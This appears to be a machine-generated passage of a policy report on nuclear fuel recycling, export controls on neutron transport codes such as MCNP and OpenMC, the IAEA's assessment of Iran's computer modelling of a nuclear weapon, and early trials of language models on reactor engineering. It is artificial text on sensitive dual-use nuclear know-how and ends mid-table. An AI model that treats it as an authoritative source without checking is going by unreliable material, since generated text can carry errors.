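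Restriction would have had drawbacks. Japan expected to pay the department about $6.3 million for experiments to determine when plutonium solutions become critical, and planned to use the results in designing a pilot plant. An accidental chain reaction can kill workers whatever the plant is for, so it would be hard to object to an ally preventing one. Nuclear energy officials said joint research also saved money, gave the United States some influence over foreign programmes and encouraged other countries to use effective safeguards.

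GAO's auditors thought the data in the Japanese project met the legal definition of sensitive technology, and that the department should have obtained formal assurances from Japan before sharing it. In 1983 the department had stopped an American company from advising a West German reprocessing plant because the company's know-how met that definition. The department argued that it could consider who the recipient was, so help for an advanced ally need not count as sensitive. GAO thought this position had some merit but no basis in the law.

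Declassification brought the United States less trade than the commission had expected in 1959, because a reprocessing industry never developed there. France built one that now reprocesses more than 1,000 tonnes of used fuel a year, and fuel made with the recovered plutonium supplies about a tenth of the country's nuclear electricity, according to Joule Post's *Can Nuclear Waste Be Recycled* (2026).

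### Whether pyroprocessing is reprocessing

Engineers at Argonne developed pyroprocessing in the 1960s as a different way to recycle used fuel. It leaves the plutonium mixed with other elements instead of producing it in pure form. South Korea, which is running out of room for used fuel, hopes to use the recovered material in a new type of reactor to reduce the waste it must store long term. The country's nuclear agreement with the United States has restricted such work since 1974.

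South Korean officials argued that the mixed product makes pyroprocessing more resistant to proliferation than PUREX. According to Aju News, supporters say the product is far too hot and radioactive to use in a weapon. The Belfer Center's *Safeguards for Pyroprocessing Plants* makes the critics' point that key steps still pose a proliferation risk.

The strength of the South Korean argument depends on who might misuse the plant. A thief would find the mixture dangerous to carry and difficult to use. A government that owned the plant would have shielding and trained chemists, and could purify the plutonium further. The mixture would also be easier to handle than used fuel, because much of the radioactive waste would be gone.

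American officials had worried about related methods long before the Korean dispute. In 1987 the Energy Department was considering limits on some unclassified defence work because of concerns about pyrochemical reprocessing, the family of methods that includes pyroprocessing. In 2011 a US official stated that "pyroprocessing is reprocessing" (Arms Control Association, 2011). The Bush and Obama administrations had previously expressed concern in public but had not been so categorical. This classification made pyroprocessing subject to the same American consent rules as the older method, regardless of its product.

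The two governments put off the dispute by agreeing to a ten-year joint study of whether the technology made technical and economic sense and whether inspectors could safeguard it. According to the Arms Control Association, neither side had enough information to say whether it would work on an industrial scale. The governments signed a new nuclear agreement in 2015, while the study was under way.

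Opponents also worried about precedent. Arms Control Association's *South Korean Reprocessing* warned that if Washington accepted Seoul's need to reprocess, it would struggle to refuse other countries. It quoted a South African nuclear official who called reprocessing "an element of contemporary power relations". It also argued that a plant would be inconsistent with the 1992 declaration in which North and South Korea promised not to have reprocessing or enrichment facilities. North Korea has since operated both kinds of plant, so the promise now restrains only South Korea.

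South Korea and the United States approved the joint report in 2021. Kim writes in *Official Approval of Korea-US Joint Research Report on Spent Nuclear Fuel Reprocessing* that the report recommended more research, but that South Korea's science ministry denied the project had reached the demonstration or commercial stage. Ten years of joint work had therefore not produced an agreed plan for a plant. Orta (2026) writes in *The U.S.-South Korea Joint Fact Sheet* that South Korea has since renewed its bid for fuel-cycle technology and that American policymakers remain hesitant.

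### The return to recycling in the United States

In May 2025 President Donald Trump ordered the Department of Energy to develop a policy on recycling used fuel. He also told it to stop most of its programme to dilute and bury surplus weapons plutonium, and to offer the plutonium to industry as reactor fuel instead. In June 2026 the Department of Energy (2026) said that it was in advanced negotiations with companies and that the plan could turn a government liability worth billions of dollars into an energy asset.

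Tennessee, Utah, Louisiana, Idaho and Oklahoma signed non-binding accords in July to host campuses that would combine waste sites with reprocessing, enrichment and fuel fabrication, according to Natter's *Nuclear Waste Could Be Headed to Five States in New US Plan* (2026). In return, the states want federal help to build new reactors. Shine, an American fusion company, has joined a consortium that wants to recycle fuel in the United States, according to World Nuclear News' *Shine, Newcleo join up to close nuclear fuel cycle* (2026). Its French-based partner, Newcleo, has begun talks with the Nuclear Regulatory Commission about a plant to make plutonium fuel, according to nuclear-news' *Newcleo Takes Key Step Towards MOX Fuel Manufacturing Facility In US* (2026).

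Recycling used fuel cuts France's need for natural uranium by 25 percent at most. Supporters of recycling point out that used fuel still contains about 90 percent of its potential energy, a figure that Joule Post attributes to the IAEA. Most of that energy is in uranium-238, which today's reactors use inefficiently, so the figure is a poor guide to what recycling would save with them. Getting much more out of used fuel would require large numbers of fast reactors, which the United States does not have.

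Recycling would not quickly solve the waste problem either. American reactors discharge about 2,000 tonnes of used fuel a year, and the country already stores about 95,000 tonnes. A plant the size of La Hague, the French reprocessing site, could treat 1,700 tonnes a year. It would need more than 50 years to treat the existing stock, and reactors would discharge fuel faster than the plant could treat it. Reprocessing also leaves highly radioactive waste that needs permanent disposal, so the five states would not remove the need for a repository.

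Security experts have objected most strongly to the plutonium offer. Kovac (2026) reported in *Trump plan to give start-ups plutonium harvested from Cold War–era nuclear weapons* that they consider it risky and that the United States has no reactors that could use the material. The plan requires no new reprocessing, since the government separated this plutonium decades ago. But it would move weapons-grade material from government sites to start-ups that have never had to guard it.

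The United States already has nuclear weapons, so domestic recycling would not add another nuclear-armed state. The main proliferation risks are theft and the effect on negotiations with other countries. Carter's restraint did not stop allies from reprocessing, which weakens the claim that American plants would cause others to follow. South Korea is a harder case because it needs American consent to reprocess. It also has less room to store its waste, so the United States would have to explain why a technology it calls sensible for managing waste in Tennessee is too dangerous for South Korea.

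## Neutron transport codes, nuclear data and criticality analysis

Anyone who handles plutonium or enriched uranium needs to know whether a given amount in a given container could start a chain reaction. Finding out by trial could kill people, so engineers calculate the answer with a neutron transport code and a nuclear data library. Reactor designers and weapons laboratories use the same tools. The US government licenses its leading codes to individual users but lets anyone download the data. An open-source code that does much of the same work has also been publicly available since 2012.

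### How a Monte Carlo code works

Nobody can predict what a single neutron will do inside a piece of material. It may bounce off a nucleus, be absorbed by one or split one, and physicists know only how likely each event is. In the 1940s scientists at Los Alamos, the American weapons laboratory, began using a method they named Monte Carlo, after the casino. A Monte Carlo code uses random numbers to simulate what happens to many neutrons, much as a gambler could estimate the odds of a dice game by playing it thousands of times.

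The code gives each neutron a starting position, direction and energy. It uses random numbers, with probabilities from the data library, to decide how far the neutron travels, which kind of nucleus it hits and what happens there. A scattered neutron continues with a new direction and energy, and the code repeats these steps until the neutron escapes or a nucleus absorbs it. If the result is fission, the code draws the number of new neutrons and stores their starting position for the next generation.

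The multiplication factor, k, compares one generation with the one before:

k = neutrons in this generation / neutrons in the previous generation

If one generation of 1,000 neutrons is followed by a generation of 980, k is 0.98 and the chain reaction is dying out. At that rate, about 364 neutrons would remain after 50 generations. A critical system has a k of exactly 1.

A simulation with k below 1 would eventually run out of neutrons, so codes usually start every generation with the same number and record the ratio of neutrons produced to neutrons started. They discard the early generations, which are affected by the user's guess about where the first neutrons started, and average the ratios from the rest. *OpenMC* (Romano, Horelik and colleagues, 2014) describes a code that estimates k in three ways from the same simulated neutrons and combines the results.

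Because the method relies on chance, two runs give slightly different answers. Simulating four times as many neutrons halves this random error but does not correct mistakes in the nuclear data or in the user's description of the problem, so a code can give a very precise answer that is wrong. Engineers therefore test codes against real experiments before relying on them.

### What engineers use the codes for

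Reactor designers calculate how k changes as the fuel burns and where in the core the heat appears. Shielding engineers start from a known radiation source and calculate how much gets through a wall or the side of a shipping cask, usually without needing k. Others use the codes to plan medical treatments or protect spacecraft. *Atmospheric carbon-14 production from neutron leakage in fusion energy systems* (2026) uses one to study a possible environmental effect of fusion power.

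The codes also help with safeguards. *PyNMC* (2026) presents software that simulates neutron multiplicity counting, which inspectors use to measure plutonium without opening its container. Restricting transport codes can therefore hinder people who design instruments for detecting diversion.

Criticality safety staff try to keep k below 1 everywhere outside a reactor, even if someone makes a mistake. They calculate k for normal work and for plausible accidents, then leave a margin for errors in the code and the data. They also decide where to put alarms that warn workers of a chain reaction.

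On 30 September 1999, three workers who didn't understand these limits accidentally started a chain reaction at a plant in Tokaimura, Japan, owned by JCO. They were preparing uranium enriched to nearly 19 percent for an experimental reactor. To save time, they bypassed the equipment designed to prevent a chain reaction and put far more uranium solution into a single tank than the rules allowed. The solution became critical, and the reaction continued for about 20 hours.

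Two of the three workers died of radiation injuries. The authorities evacuated about 160 nearby residents and told some 310,000 others to stay indoors. JCO had changed its procedures without the regulator's approval and had not properly taught the workers about criticality. The regulator had accepted that such an accident could not realistically happen at the plant.

The plant already had a safe limit, so better software would not have prevented the accident. The workers did not know why the limit mattered. The explanation they needed is in any introduction to criticality safety and would be of almost no use to a weapons programme.

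### Three legal treatments for similar software

US export controls on transport codes do not depend on how powerful the codes are. Entry 0D999 on the Commerce Department's control list covers software that models neutron behaviour, radiation transport or hydrodynamics (the motion of fluids). According to the online Code of Federal Regulations (eCFR), this entry requires a licence only for exports to North Korea and Iraq. Separate sanctions restrict exports to some other countries, including Iran.

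Commerce also regulates software exports based on how the recipient will use the software. eCFR's *Restrictions on certain nuclear end-uses* requires a licence for any item under Commerce's authority if the exporter knows it will help with nuclear explosives or with nuclear facilities outside safeguards. The same applies to enrichment, reprocessing, heavy-water production and plutonium fuel, even under safeguards. The rule exempts a list of countries. Officials reviewing an application consider whether the software suits the stated purpose and whether that purpose makes sense for the user.

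The Energy Department regulates the two most requested American codes, MCNP and SCALE, under the much stricter Part 810. MCNP is a Monte Carlo code from Los Alamos, and SCALE is a set of programs from Oak Ridge National Laboratory for reactor, shielding and criticality calculations. The Radiation Safety Information Computational Center, or RSICC, distributes both from Oak Ridge. According to RSICC, the department decided in February 2023 to control SCALE, but Valentine (2024), in *Radiation Safety Information Computational Center (RSICC)*, described control as still under consideration in December 2024.

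Open-source software falls outside both sets of rules. Commerce's export regulations (the EAR) do not cover software published without restrictions on further distribution, according to the Linux Foundation's *The EAR and Open Source Software*. The end-use rule covers only items under Commerce's authority, so it does not apply to published code either. Part 810 also excludes public information.

Whether the US government controls a transport code depends largely on whether the code's owner has published it. If the Energy Department posted MCNP online, the code would become public information but remain just as useful to a weapons programme. In *Milling the F/LOSS*, Zeitouni (2022) criticises regulators for in effect labelling public software harmless, whatever its potential uses.

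The exclusion covers the software but not necessarily help with using it. An American engineer who showed a foreign enrichment company how to apply an open-source code to its plant could still be giving assistance under Part 810.

### Getting a copy of MCNP

Applicants must first register with RSICC, giving their employer, funding sources and every citizenship. They then write a detailed statement of what they will use the code for and which kinds of system they will model. RSICC asks for this statement in the first person because regulators want to know what the individual intends, not just the organisation. Applicants must also declare any work on fuel-cycle plants, ships or spacecraft.

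RSICC gives copies of the program only to US persons and to citizens of countries with general authorization under Part 810. That excludes citizens of China, India and Russia, even those studying at an American university, unless they count as US persons. RSICC gives some of them access through a cloud server, deciding case by case. They can run calculations there without having a copy of the program, and Oak Ridge monitors who uses it, as FedScoop reported.

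The licence covers one person, one employer and one stated purpose. Someone who changes jobs must apply again and prove that the old copy is gone, if necessary with photographs of the broken discs. Anyone who wants the source code, which would let them change the program, must explain why, and applicants who are not US persons also need the NNSA's approval. If an organisation runs the code on a shared computer, every administrator who could open the files needs a licence, and the organisation must send RSICC a list of users each year.

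Since November 2025 RSICC has charged $940 for a package, or $1,182 if the applicant needs a more extensive review. People allowed only cloud access pay $1,750. Nuclear engineering students and staff at American universities pay nothing.

Los Alamos National Laboratory also restricts its training. Nobody can attend an MCNP class without a licence, according to its *Frequently Asked Questions*. Its *MCNP® Online Class Registration* form (2021) asks for citizenship and has spaces for staff to record export approval and a check against lists of banned people.

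The government has been less consistent about the manual. In November 2001 an export control office ordered its removal from public websites, according to an archived page from Los Alamos National Laboratory. RSICC now sends users to the laboratory's website to read it.

Despite the licensing system, many people have MCNP. According to Valentine (2023), RSICC had distributed more than 28,000 copies of it since 2010, over 27 percent of them to foreign organisations, and more than 12,000 copies of SCALE. Licensing has, however, given the government a record of who received a copy of MCNP and for what purpose.

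### The open-source alternative

Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology began writing OpenMC in 2011 and released it in December 2012. They wanted it to run well on the largest supercomputers, and early versions ran efficiently on more than 100,000 processors. Anyone can download, modify and share the code without stating a purpose.

Romano and colleagues acknowledged in 2014 that their code lacked the decades of user feedback behind MCNP. It could simulate only neutrons and had few of the shortcuts that make difficult shielding problems manageable. But it read nuclear data in the same format as MCNP, so users could run both codes on the same data and compare the results.

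OpenMC has since gained many contributors and can now also simulate gamma rays. Romano et al. (2024) call it an enduring presence in nuclear engineering after 13 years of continuous development. Some researchers choose it because it is free of controls. *PyNMC* lists the absence of licensing and export-control barriers among its advantages over MCNPX-PoliMi, a variant of MCNP specialised for simulating radiation detectors.

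OpenMC still depends on its licensed rivals in some fields. *Simulating scintillation detector responses with OpenMC and pyMPPost* (2026) describes how researchers used OpenMC for part of what MCNPX-PoliMi does. They made OpenMC produce files that the older system's existing software could read, which avoided rewriting its detector models, and then checked the results against MCNPX-PoliMi. Other researchers had already compared MCNPX-PoliMi with measurements, in one case matching a detector's neutron count to within 3 percent.

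### Why the nuclear data became free

Both codes can use the Evaluated Nuclear Data File, or ENDF/B, the main American nuclear data library. The Atomic Energy Commission started the project in 1966 to replace the many separate libraries then in use. Specialists combine measurements with theory to estimate the probability of each reaction at each neutron energy and test the results against experiments.

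Dunford recounts in *Evaluated Nuclear Data File ENDF/B-VI* that when the fifth version of the library came out in 1979, its government sponsor limited significant parts to users in the United States and at Canada's Chalk River laboratory. Others had to ask for individual files. The specialists who produced the library mostly disliked the decision, and it annoyed users abroad. The one benefit Dunford saw was that it led to strong independent data projects in other countries.

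Britain and Germany had begun their own libraries in the 1960s, so some foreign expertise predated the restriction. But the restriction gave other countries a reason to stop relying on American data, and Washington lost some of its influence over the data they used.

In the early 1980s responsibility for funding the library moved from reactor development to basic research, and the new sponsors promised to lift the restrictions. They released the sixth version freely in 1989 and 1990, through data centres that included one at Obninsk in the Soviet Union. That version contained some data from China. The government still restricted the fifth version, and White (1991) reminded staff of those limits in an Oak Ridge memorandum, *Availability of the Official Release of ENDF/B VI*. Most of the fifth version became public only in 1994, according to *ENDF/B-5* (Lemmel, 1994).

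Anyone can download the whole current nuclear data library, ENDF/B-VIII.1, from the National Nuclear Data Center as a single 1.3-gigabyte file. It came out in August 2024 with improved data for uranium and plutonium. The following year, Los Alamos National Laboratory published the same data in a form ready for transport codes, described in *Lib81* (2025). RSICC now distributes the latest MCNP without data and tells users to download the files themselves.

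Laboratories still check what their staff write about the data. In October 2024, Nobre (2024) noted in *ENDF report* that the long paper explaining the new library was in export-control review, although the library itself had been public for more than a month.

### Benchmarks for checking a code

Engineers judge how far to trust a code by using it to calculate the results of past experiments. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *International Criticality Safety Benchmark Evaluation Project (ICSBEP) Handbook* is the main collection of such experiments. The 2025 edition has more than 84,000 pages and covers 5,184 arrangements of material that were critical, nearly critical or safely below critical. Its main purpose is to help safety staff set margins and place alarms.

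To turn an old experiment into a benchmark, evaluators have to establish exactly what the experimenters built, including the impurities in each part, and estimate how much each uncertainty could affect the result. Percher (2025) points out that they often do this decades later, when they can't ask the people who ran the experiment.

The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency gives the handbook to named users who explain in detail how they will use it, and they must ask again for each new edition. According to the agency's *International Criticality Safety Benchmark Evaluation Project (ICSBEP)*, approved users can also get ready-made models of the experiments for one transport code, and models for MCNP and other codes are planned.

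| Resource | Who can get it | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|
| MCNP and SCALE | US persons and citizens of generally authorized countries; a few others through the cloud | Individual licence for a stated purpose and employer |
| OpenMC | Anyone | None on purpose or nationality |
| ENDF/B-VIII.1 data | Anyone | None; free download |
| Criticality benchmark handbook | Named users the agency approves | Detailed statement of use, renewed for each edition |

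### Whether the licences still help

OpenMC is free and can use the same data as MCNP, which may weaken the case for licensing MCNP. Governments with nuclear laboratories don't need either code. France, Finland and Japan have written their own, called TRIPOLI, Serpent and MVP. An American licence therefore matters most to individuals and to countries with little experience of this kind of software.

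Supporters of the licences can answer that a code's equations are only part of its value. *Neutronics Calculation Advances at Los Alamos* (2021) estimates that MCNP and its data represent more than 750 person-years of work, and describes the extensive tests MCNP's developers run. This was a strong argument in 2012, but it weakens each time someone tests the open code and publishes the result. For example, *Time-dependent Monte Carlo in fissile systems with beta-delayed neutron precursors* (2021) compares OpenMC with both MCNP and an experiment from the benchmark handbook. Later users can read the comparison without access to MCNP or the handbook.

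The benchmarks are harder to replace, because a new programme could not quickly repeat thousands of experiments. This makes the case for controlling the handbook stronger than the case for controlling MCNP, since the handbook can be used to test any code. Even so, controlling the handbook would be only partly effective, because the specialists who prepare ENDF/B adjust some of its values so that calculations match benchmark experiments, as Nobre's slides show. Anyone who downloads the data therefore benefits from those experiments, even without seeing the results.

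MCNP used to have better user support, with classes and many experienced users. OpenMC now has extensive documentation and an active community, and AI agents that can run transport codes may further reduce the need for human teachers.

A record of who requested MCNP is the one benefit of licensing it that does not depend on the code being better than alternatives such as OpenMC. Valentine says that the FBI, the Energy Department's inspector general and the US Attorney's Office have all used RSICC's licensing records in investigations of its customers. He does not say what they found. Investigators can use the records to compare what a person claimed to be doing with what the person did. But someone planning to help a weapons programme could avoid leaving such a record by downloading OpenMC.

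Legitimate users spend time and money getting licences. Licensing also makes research harder to check, since scientists who publish MCNP results cannot give readers the code. Valentine expected the rules to have a limited effect on the American criticality safety community, but many of its members work for organisations that already have licences. A foreign student who is not a citizen of a listed country has much more trouble.

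The licences are still useful for keeping records and controlling expert help, but they no longer keep the basic capability out of reach. Tightening them would probably push more users towards OpenMC, just as the 1979 restriction encouraged foreign data projects, and the government would then know less about who was doing such calculations.

### When a calculation becomes weapons work

A transport code tracks neutrons in the same way whether the user is modelling a storage rack or a weapon. The two uses differ in the problem the user sets, the experimental data available to check the answer, and the expertise of the people involved. RSICC asks applicants about intended use to try to learn what problem they will model, but it has to rely largely on what they tell it.

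The handbook's criticality benchmarks show how well a code predicts whether an arrangement is critical or close to it. A weapons designer also has to answer other questions, and the most relevant test results are secret. Without them, a new programme would struggle to tell how wrong its calculations were.

Experience matters because a code will usually produce a number even when the user has described the problem badly. Spotting such errors takes tacit knowledge of the kind MacKenzie and Spinardi described. A copy of a transport code is therefore weak evidence of a weapons programme. Files describing what someone calculated are much better evidence, and the IAEA had to interpret evidence of that kind when it investigated Iran's computer modelling.

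## What inspectors made of Iran's computer modelling

In November 2011 the IAEA told its board that Iran had allegedly simulated a nuclear weapon on computers. A simulation uses no uranium, so inspectors cannot discover it by counting and weighing material. The agency had to judge from documents, many supplied by other governments, whether Iranian scientists had used common calculation methods to study a weapon. Four years later it concluded that some of the scientists had.

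### The allegations of 2011

In the most serious allegation about modelling, two governments that the IAEA did not name said Iran had simulated parts of a uranium weapon in 2008 and 2009 and calculated the power of the explosion. Inspectors saw the reported results. They wrote that the use of such studies for anything other than a nuclear explosive was "unclear to the Agency" and asked Iran to explain.

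Other reports were less direct. One government said that in 1997 Iranian representatives had asked an institute in a nuclear-weapon state for training in Monte Carlo neutron calculations and the effect of shock waves on metals. Another said that in 2005 a senior official in a military research organisation had asked a university for help with criticality calculations relevant to a weapon.

Inspectors also searched ten years of scientific literature. They found papers on neutron transport by researchers at two Iranian universities, and other Iranian papers on modelling explosives. The IAEA noted that reactor physicists and designers of conventional weapons commonly do such studies, which can also help develop a nuclear weapon, and it did not treat the papers as proof of anything.

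The agency therefore judged a calculation mainly by the problem it was meant to solve. A paper on neutron transport could help design a reactor, a radiation shield or a weapon, but inspectors could think of only one reason to calculate the yield of a nuclear explosion. Because their argument rested on the lack of any other explanation, Iran could have answered it by naming a civilian use, but instead it denied that the work had taken place.

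The rest of the annex gave inspectors reasons to take the modelling reports seriously. In 2005 the agency learned that one government had obtained a collection of documents, which eventually ran to more than a thousand pages. They described Iranian work, mostly in 2002 and 2003, on explosives and on fitting a new payload to a missile. More than ten governments supplied further information, and the agency added satellite images, interviews and its own research. It judged the information "overall, credible" because the sources agreed on the people, organisations, dates and technical content.

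That agreement supports the general account better than the claim about 2008 and 2009, which rested on information from two governments. Because intelligence services share information, outsiders could not tell whether those governments had separate sources or had relied on the same one.

### Iran's denials and the critics' doubts

Iran had answered many of the earlier allegations in May 2008 with a 117-page assessment. It confirmed some names, places and organisations but called the documents "forged" and the data "fabricated". It also argued that anyone could have manipulated the missile studies because they were electronic files. The IAEA replied that forgery was unlikely, given how much material there was and how complex it was.

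At a meeting in Tehran that month, Iranian officials agreed that the information about the missile payload would amount to a nuclear weapons programme if it were true. The two sides still disagreed about whether the documents containing that information were genuine.

Robert Kelley, an American nuclear engineer who had led IAEA inspections in Iraq, was one of the best-known critics of the 2011 annex. He wrote for Bloomberg in January 2012 that all but three of its items were undated or concerned events before 2004. The simulations of 2008 and 2009 were among the three, but he said outsiders could not evaluate a claim attributed only to two unnamed governments. He was also suspicious of a document leaked to the press in 2009 about Iranian work on a neutron source, because nobody had established where the document came from.

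Kelley was right that the annex mostly covered old events, but its account of modelling was largely new. In 2008 the agency had told its board that it had no information on Iranian nuclear physics studies related to a weapon.

Sceptics had a better example in another leak, a graph that the Associated Press published in November 2012. Officials from a country critical of Iran said it came from Iranian calculations of a nuclear explosion. The physicists Yousaf Butt and Ferenc Dalnoki-Veress pointed out in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that its numbers contained a large error, which they thought was either careless work or an amateurish hoax. The error did not prove forgery, since real scientists also make mistakes, but a single page of unknown origin could not show who had done the calculation or why.

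A PBS opinion article (2011) objected that the IAEA constantly used the word "alleged" for the most worrying issues. The agency was at least open about how much it had not confirmed. It used firmer language when it returned to the subject in 2015.

### What the agency concluded in 2015

In July 2015, on the day Iran and six powers concluded their nuclear deal, Iran and the IAEA agreed to settle the remaining questions about past weapons work by the end of the year. The IAEA gave its conclusions in *Final Assessment on Past and Present Outstanding Issues regarding Iran's Nuclear Programme* (2015).

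Iran said the published neutron calculations came from the work of one researcher, who had written a doctoral thesis on the subject. Officials showed inspectors the thesis in April 2015. They said nobody in Iran had ever modelled a nuclear weapon. Iran described its modelling of explosives as conventional military work and refused to discuss it in detail.

Inspectors noticed that some passages and numbers in the Iranian papers matched those in the secret studies that other governments had given them. The same scientists may have written both, or a forger may have copied from the published papers to make a false document look authentic. The IAEA reported the similarity without saying which explanation it preferred.

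The IAEA assessed that Iran had modelled a nuclear explosive device on computers before 2004 and between 2005 and 2009. It described the calculations as "incomplete and fragmented", and accepted that some of the explosives modelling could also apply to conventional weapons.

The agency concluded that Iran had carried out a range of work relevant to a weapon as a coordinated effort until the end of 2003. Some activities continued after that without the same coordination, but the agency had no credible indications of any after 2009. The work had not gone beyond feasibility studies, scientific studies and the acquisition of certain skills and capabilities. The agency also found no credible sign that Iran had diverted nuclear material for the work.

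The later simulations are harder to interpret than the earlier ones because the coordinated effort had ended. They might have been an attempt to preserve expertise or the work of a few groups that carried on, and the agency did not say what Iran's leaders intended. Either way, the people involved could have gained experience that would be useful if the government restarted a weapons programme.

### People, connections and concealment

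Inspectors also considered who had done the work. During the 2015 talks, Iran confirmed much of what the agency had heard about the organisations involved but denied that they had formed a nuclear weapons programme. A link to a military organisation made a nuclear weapons purpose more likely but did not establish it, because armies also need conventional explosives and some of the researchers worked at universities.

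Connections with other activities were stronger evidence. A physicist might study neutrons for many reasons, but a programme that also develops suitable detonators and a new missile payload has fewer innocent explanations. The agency examined 12 areas of work separately, then looked at how they fitted together over time. This method can mislead, because investigators who already suspect a weapons programme may see connections between unrelated projects.

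Some of the evidence looked weaker on re-examination. The IAEA found that an alleged secret process for preparing uranium was technically flawed and worse than the technology in Iran's declared programme. An apparent discrepancy in Iran's uranium accounts was within normal measurement uncertainty. The agency had also downgraded one of its indicators of work on neutron sources, the subject of the document Kelley distrusted. These corrections gave some support to the critics but did not change the overall finding.

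The clearest evidence of concealment came from Parchin, a military site where inspectors suspected that Iran had tested explosives. In February 2012, they asked to visit one of its buildings. Satellite images then showed workers covering the building, replacing parts of it and clearing the ground around it. When inspectors entered in September 2015, the large chamber they were looking for was not there. Iran said the building had always stored chemicals for making explosives, but environmental samples did not support this. The IAEA said the alterations had "seriously undermined" its ability to verify what had happened.

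Events at Parchin gave reason to doubt Iran's general denials, but they could not show that anyone had simulated a weapon. The simulations were not alleged to have taken place there, and a government can have other reasons to hide a military site. The modelling finding still depended mainly on the calculations and the governments that had supplied them.

### What Section T banned

The 2015 deal, formally the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action, was meant to make such investigations easier by banning certain work in advance. Section T of its first annex listed activities that could contribute to a nuclear weapon. The first, in the text published by the UN Security Council (2016), is "designing, developing, acquiring, or using computer models to simulate nuclear explosive devices". Iran promised not to do this and could not ask for an exception.

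Section T treated some physical equipment more leniently. Iran could use certain detonation systems, and certain cameras and X-ray equipment for recording explosions, if the Joint Commission approved them for non-nuclear purposes and their use was monitored. The commission consisted of the parties to the deal, including Iran. *There Is No Crisis in JCPOA Section T* (Blanc, 2017) gives oil exploration laboratories as an example of civilian sites that might have such detonation systems.

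This arrangement followed the agency's earlier reasoning about purpose. Iran could get a licence for equipment with both civilian and weapons uses, but not for simulating a nuclear explosion. Section T did not ban neutron transport codes, which Iran needed for its power station and research reactors, but using the same codes to simulate a weapon would have broken the deal.

Brookings' *Preventing Iranian nuclear weapons work* (2017) argued that a broad ban made it simpler to confront Iran, because other governments would no longer have to argue about what Iran intended. That is convincing for listed equipment that Iran had not asked permission to use. It is less convincing for software, because inspectors first had to establish what a calculation was simulating, which was difficult. Once they had done so, Iran could not defend the work as civilian.

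### Whether anyone could verify it

Unlike many other parts of the deal, Section T did not mention the IAEA or specify how compliance would be checked. Russia concluded that the agency had no authority over it, but Western governments and the agency disagreed. In September 2017 the agency's head, Yukiya Amano, said "our tools are limited", according to VietNamNet's *IAEA chief calls for clarity on disputed section of Iran nuclear deal* (2017). He pointed out that Section T did not commit Iran to declaring relevant work or giving inspectors access to it.

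The physicist David Albright and Olli Heinonen, a former head of the agency's safeguards department, wanted a much stricter system. In *Verifying Section T of the Iran Nuclear Deal* (2017), they called for Iran to declare the relevant sites and equipment, and for inspectors to visit military sites. They thought it likely that Iran was not meeting some of the conditions.

Blanc replied that nobody had made a credible accusation of banned work. He said the agency reportedly believed that the Additional Protocol, an agreement that gives inspectors wider access, would let it do 90 to 95 percent of what Section T might require. For the rest, it could use the deal's special procedure for demanding access. He also doubted that Iran would make an honest declaration.

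The agency's technical managers wanted a detailed list of equipment that should cause concern. Blanc warned that such a list could in effect permit anything just below its limits and discourage inspectors from considering context. The US Energy Department had given a similar reason for refusing to adopt a closed list of assistance under Part 810.

Blanc had the better argument about lists, but regular inspections would have done little to detect modelling anyway. Inspectors can visit the room that houses a detonation system, but a scientist can run a simulation on an ordinary computer and delete the files. Without a tip from an insider or an intelligence service, inspectors would not know where to look. Amano's complaint about limited tools therefore applied most strongly to modelling, the first item in Section T.

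In *Iran's Likely Violations of Section T*, Gorwitz, Giveh and Albright (2024) looked for banned modelling in 157 published Iranian scientific articles, chosen from several hundred because they might be relevant to weapons. They concluded that Iran was likely violating the ban under the cover of academic research, and that its scientists had saved time by modifying open-source codes.

Gorwitz and colleagues' survey shows that Iran has people with useful skills, but it is weaker evidence of a violation. They selected articles for possible relevance to weapons, so the articles' apparent relevance is unsurprising. They also acknowledged that Iran's cover stories are often difficult to assess. In 2011 the IAEA found similar publications and noted their ordinary uses. The 2024 accusation came from a private institute, and the IAEA has not made the same finding.

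### After the deal

The United States left the deal in 2018, and Iran later stopped applying the Additional Protocol, on which Blanc's confidence had largely depended. In August 2025, France, Germany and Britain started the process to restore UN sanctions. The sanctions returned in late September, along with older Security Council resolutions that restrict Iran's nuclear activities, according to the Arms Control Association's *Iran to Suspend IAEA Deal After UN Sanctions Return* (2025).

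China, Iran and Russia rejected this step as "legally and procedurally flawed" in the United Nations' *Letter dated 18 October 2025* (2025). They held that the resolution endorsing the deal expired that day as planned. Section T had no end date, but Iran's Foreign Ministry declared that all the deal's provisions were "considered terminated", as quoted in Iran Daily's *Iran announces JCPOA termination; blasts UN resolutions revival* (2025).

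The dispute affects what inspectors can demand. One of the restored resolutions, from 2010, requires Iran to cooperate on questions about possible weapons work and to provide access to people and documents. The Russian Foreign Ministry says in its *Foreign Ministry Statement on Expiration of UN Security Council Resolution 2231* (2025) that the restoration was invalid, which would leave inspectors with only the Non-Proliferation Treaty and Iran's basic safeguards agreement. The treaty forbids Iran to make a nuclear weapon but does not mention computer models. Albright and Heinonen had praised Section T for closing that loophole, which Iran's position reopens.

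Inspectors also face the more basic problem of access. Iran still keeps them out of the bombed sites, and their only inspections in the latest quarter were at the Bushehr power station (Murphy, 2026, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites*). Iran told the IAEA in November 2026 that talks on monitoring could not proceed while the United States was threatening to attack (Associated Press, 2026, *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed*).

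Iran has also objected to an American reward of up to $20 million for information about its nuclear programme. The reward might produce the insider evidence needed to investigate modelling. It would also give people a reason to invent such evidence, and inspectors would find fabrications harder to detect because they have so little access in Iran.

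## Language models doing reactor and fuel-cycle engineering

Setting up a neutron calculation used to take a trained person. Engineers now ask language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, to do parts of that work, including planning simulations, writing input for reactor codes and running the codes. They also ask the models to draft licence applications. Most public information about this comes from legitimate users, who have reported both failures and successes.

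### A day of trials at Oak Ridge

*Exploring the Capabilities of the Frontier Large Language Models for Nuclear Energy* (Almeldein, Alnaggar et al., 2025) describes how Oak Ridge National Laboratory gave 14 teams of researchers one day, 1 May 2025, to try language models on problems from their own fields. Six teams worked on fusion and eight on fission. Most used versions of OpenAI's ChatGPT, from GPT-4 to the reasoning model o3, and a few also tried competitors such as Google's Gemini.

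The models did best at the start of a project, when they summarised literature, pointed out missing experiments and split large problems into tasks. One fusion team used them to write a research proposal in a few hours. The models did worse on details, and no team finished the day with production-ready code. Six tasks from the fission projects show this pattern.

| Task | What the models produced | What went wrong |
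|---|---|---|
| Raising a power reactor's output | A plan for linking neutron, heat, fuel and structural codes | Input for SCALE was "very far from functional" |
| Building a fast substitute for a Monte Carlo code | A research plan and reasonable code | No public data to train the substitute |
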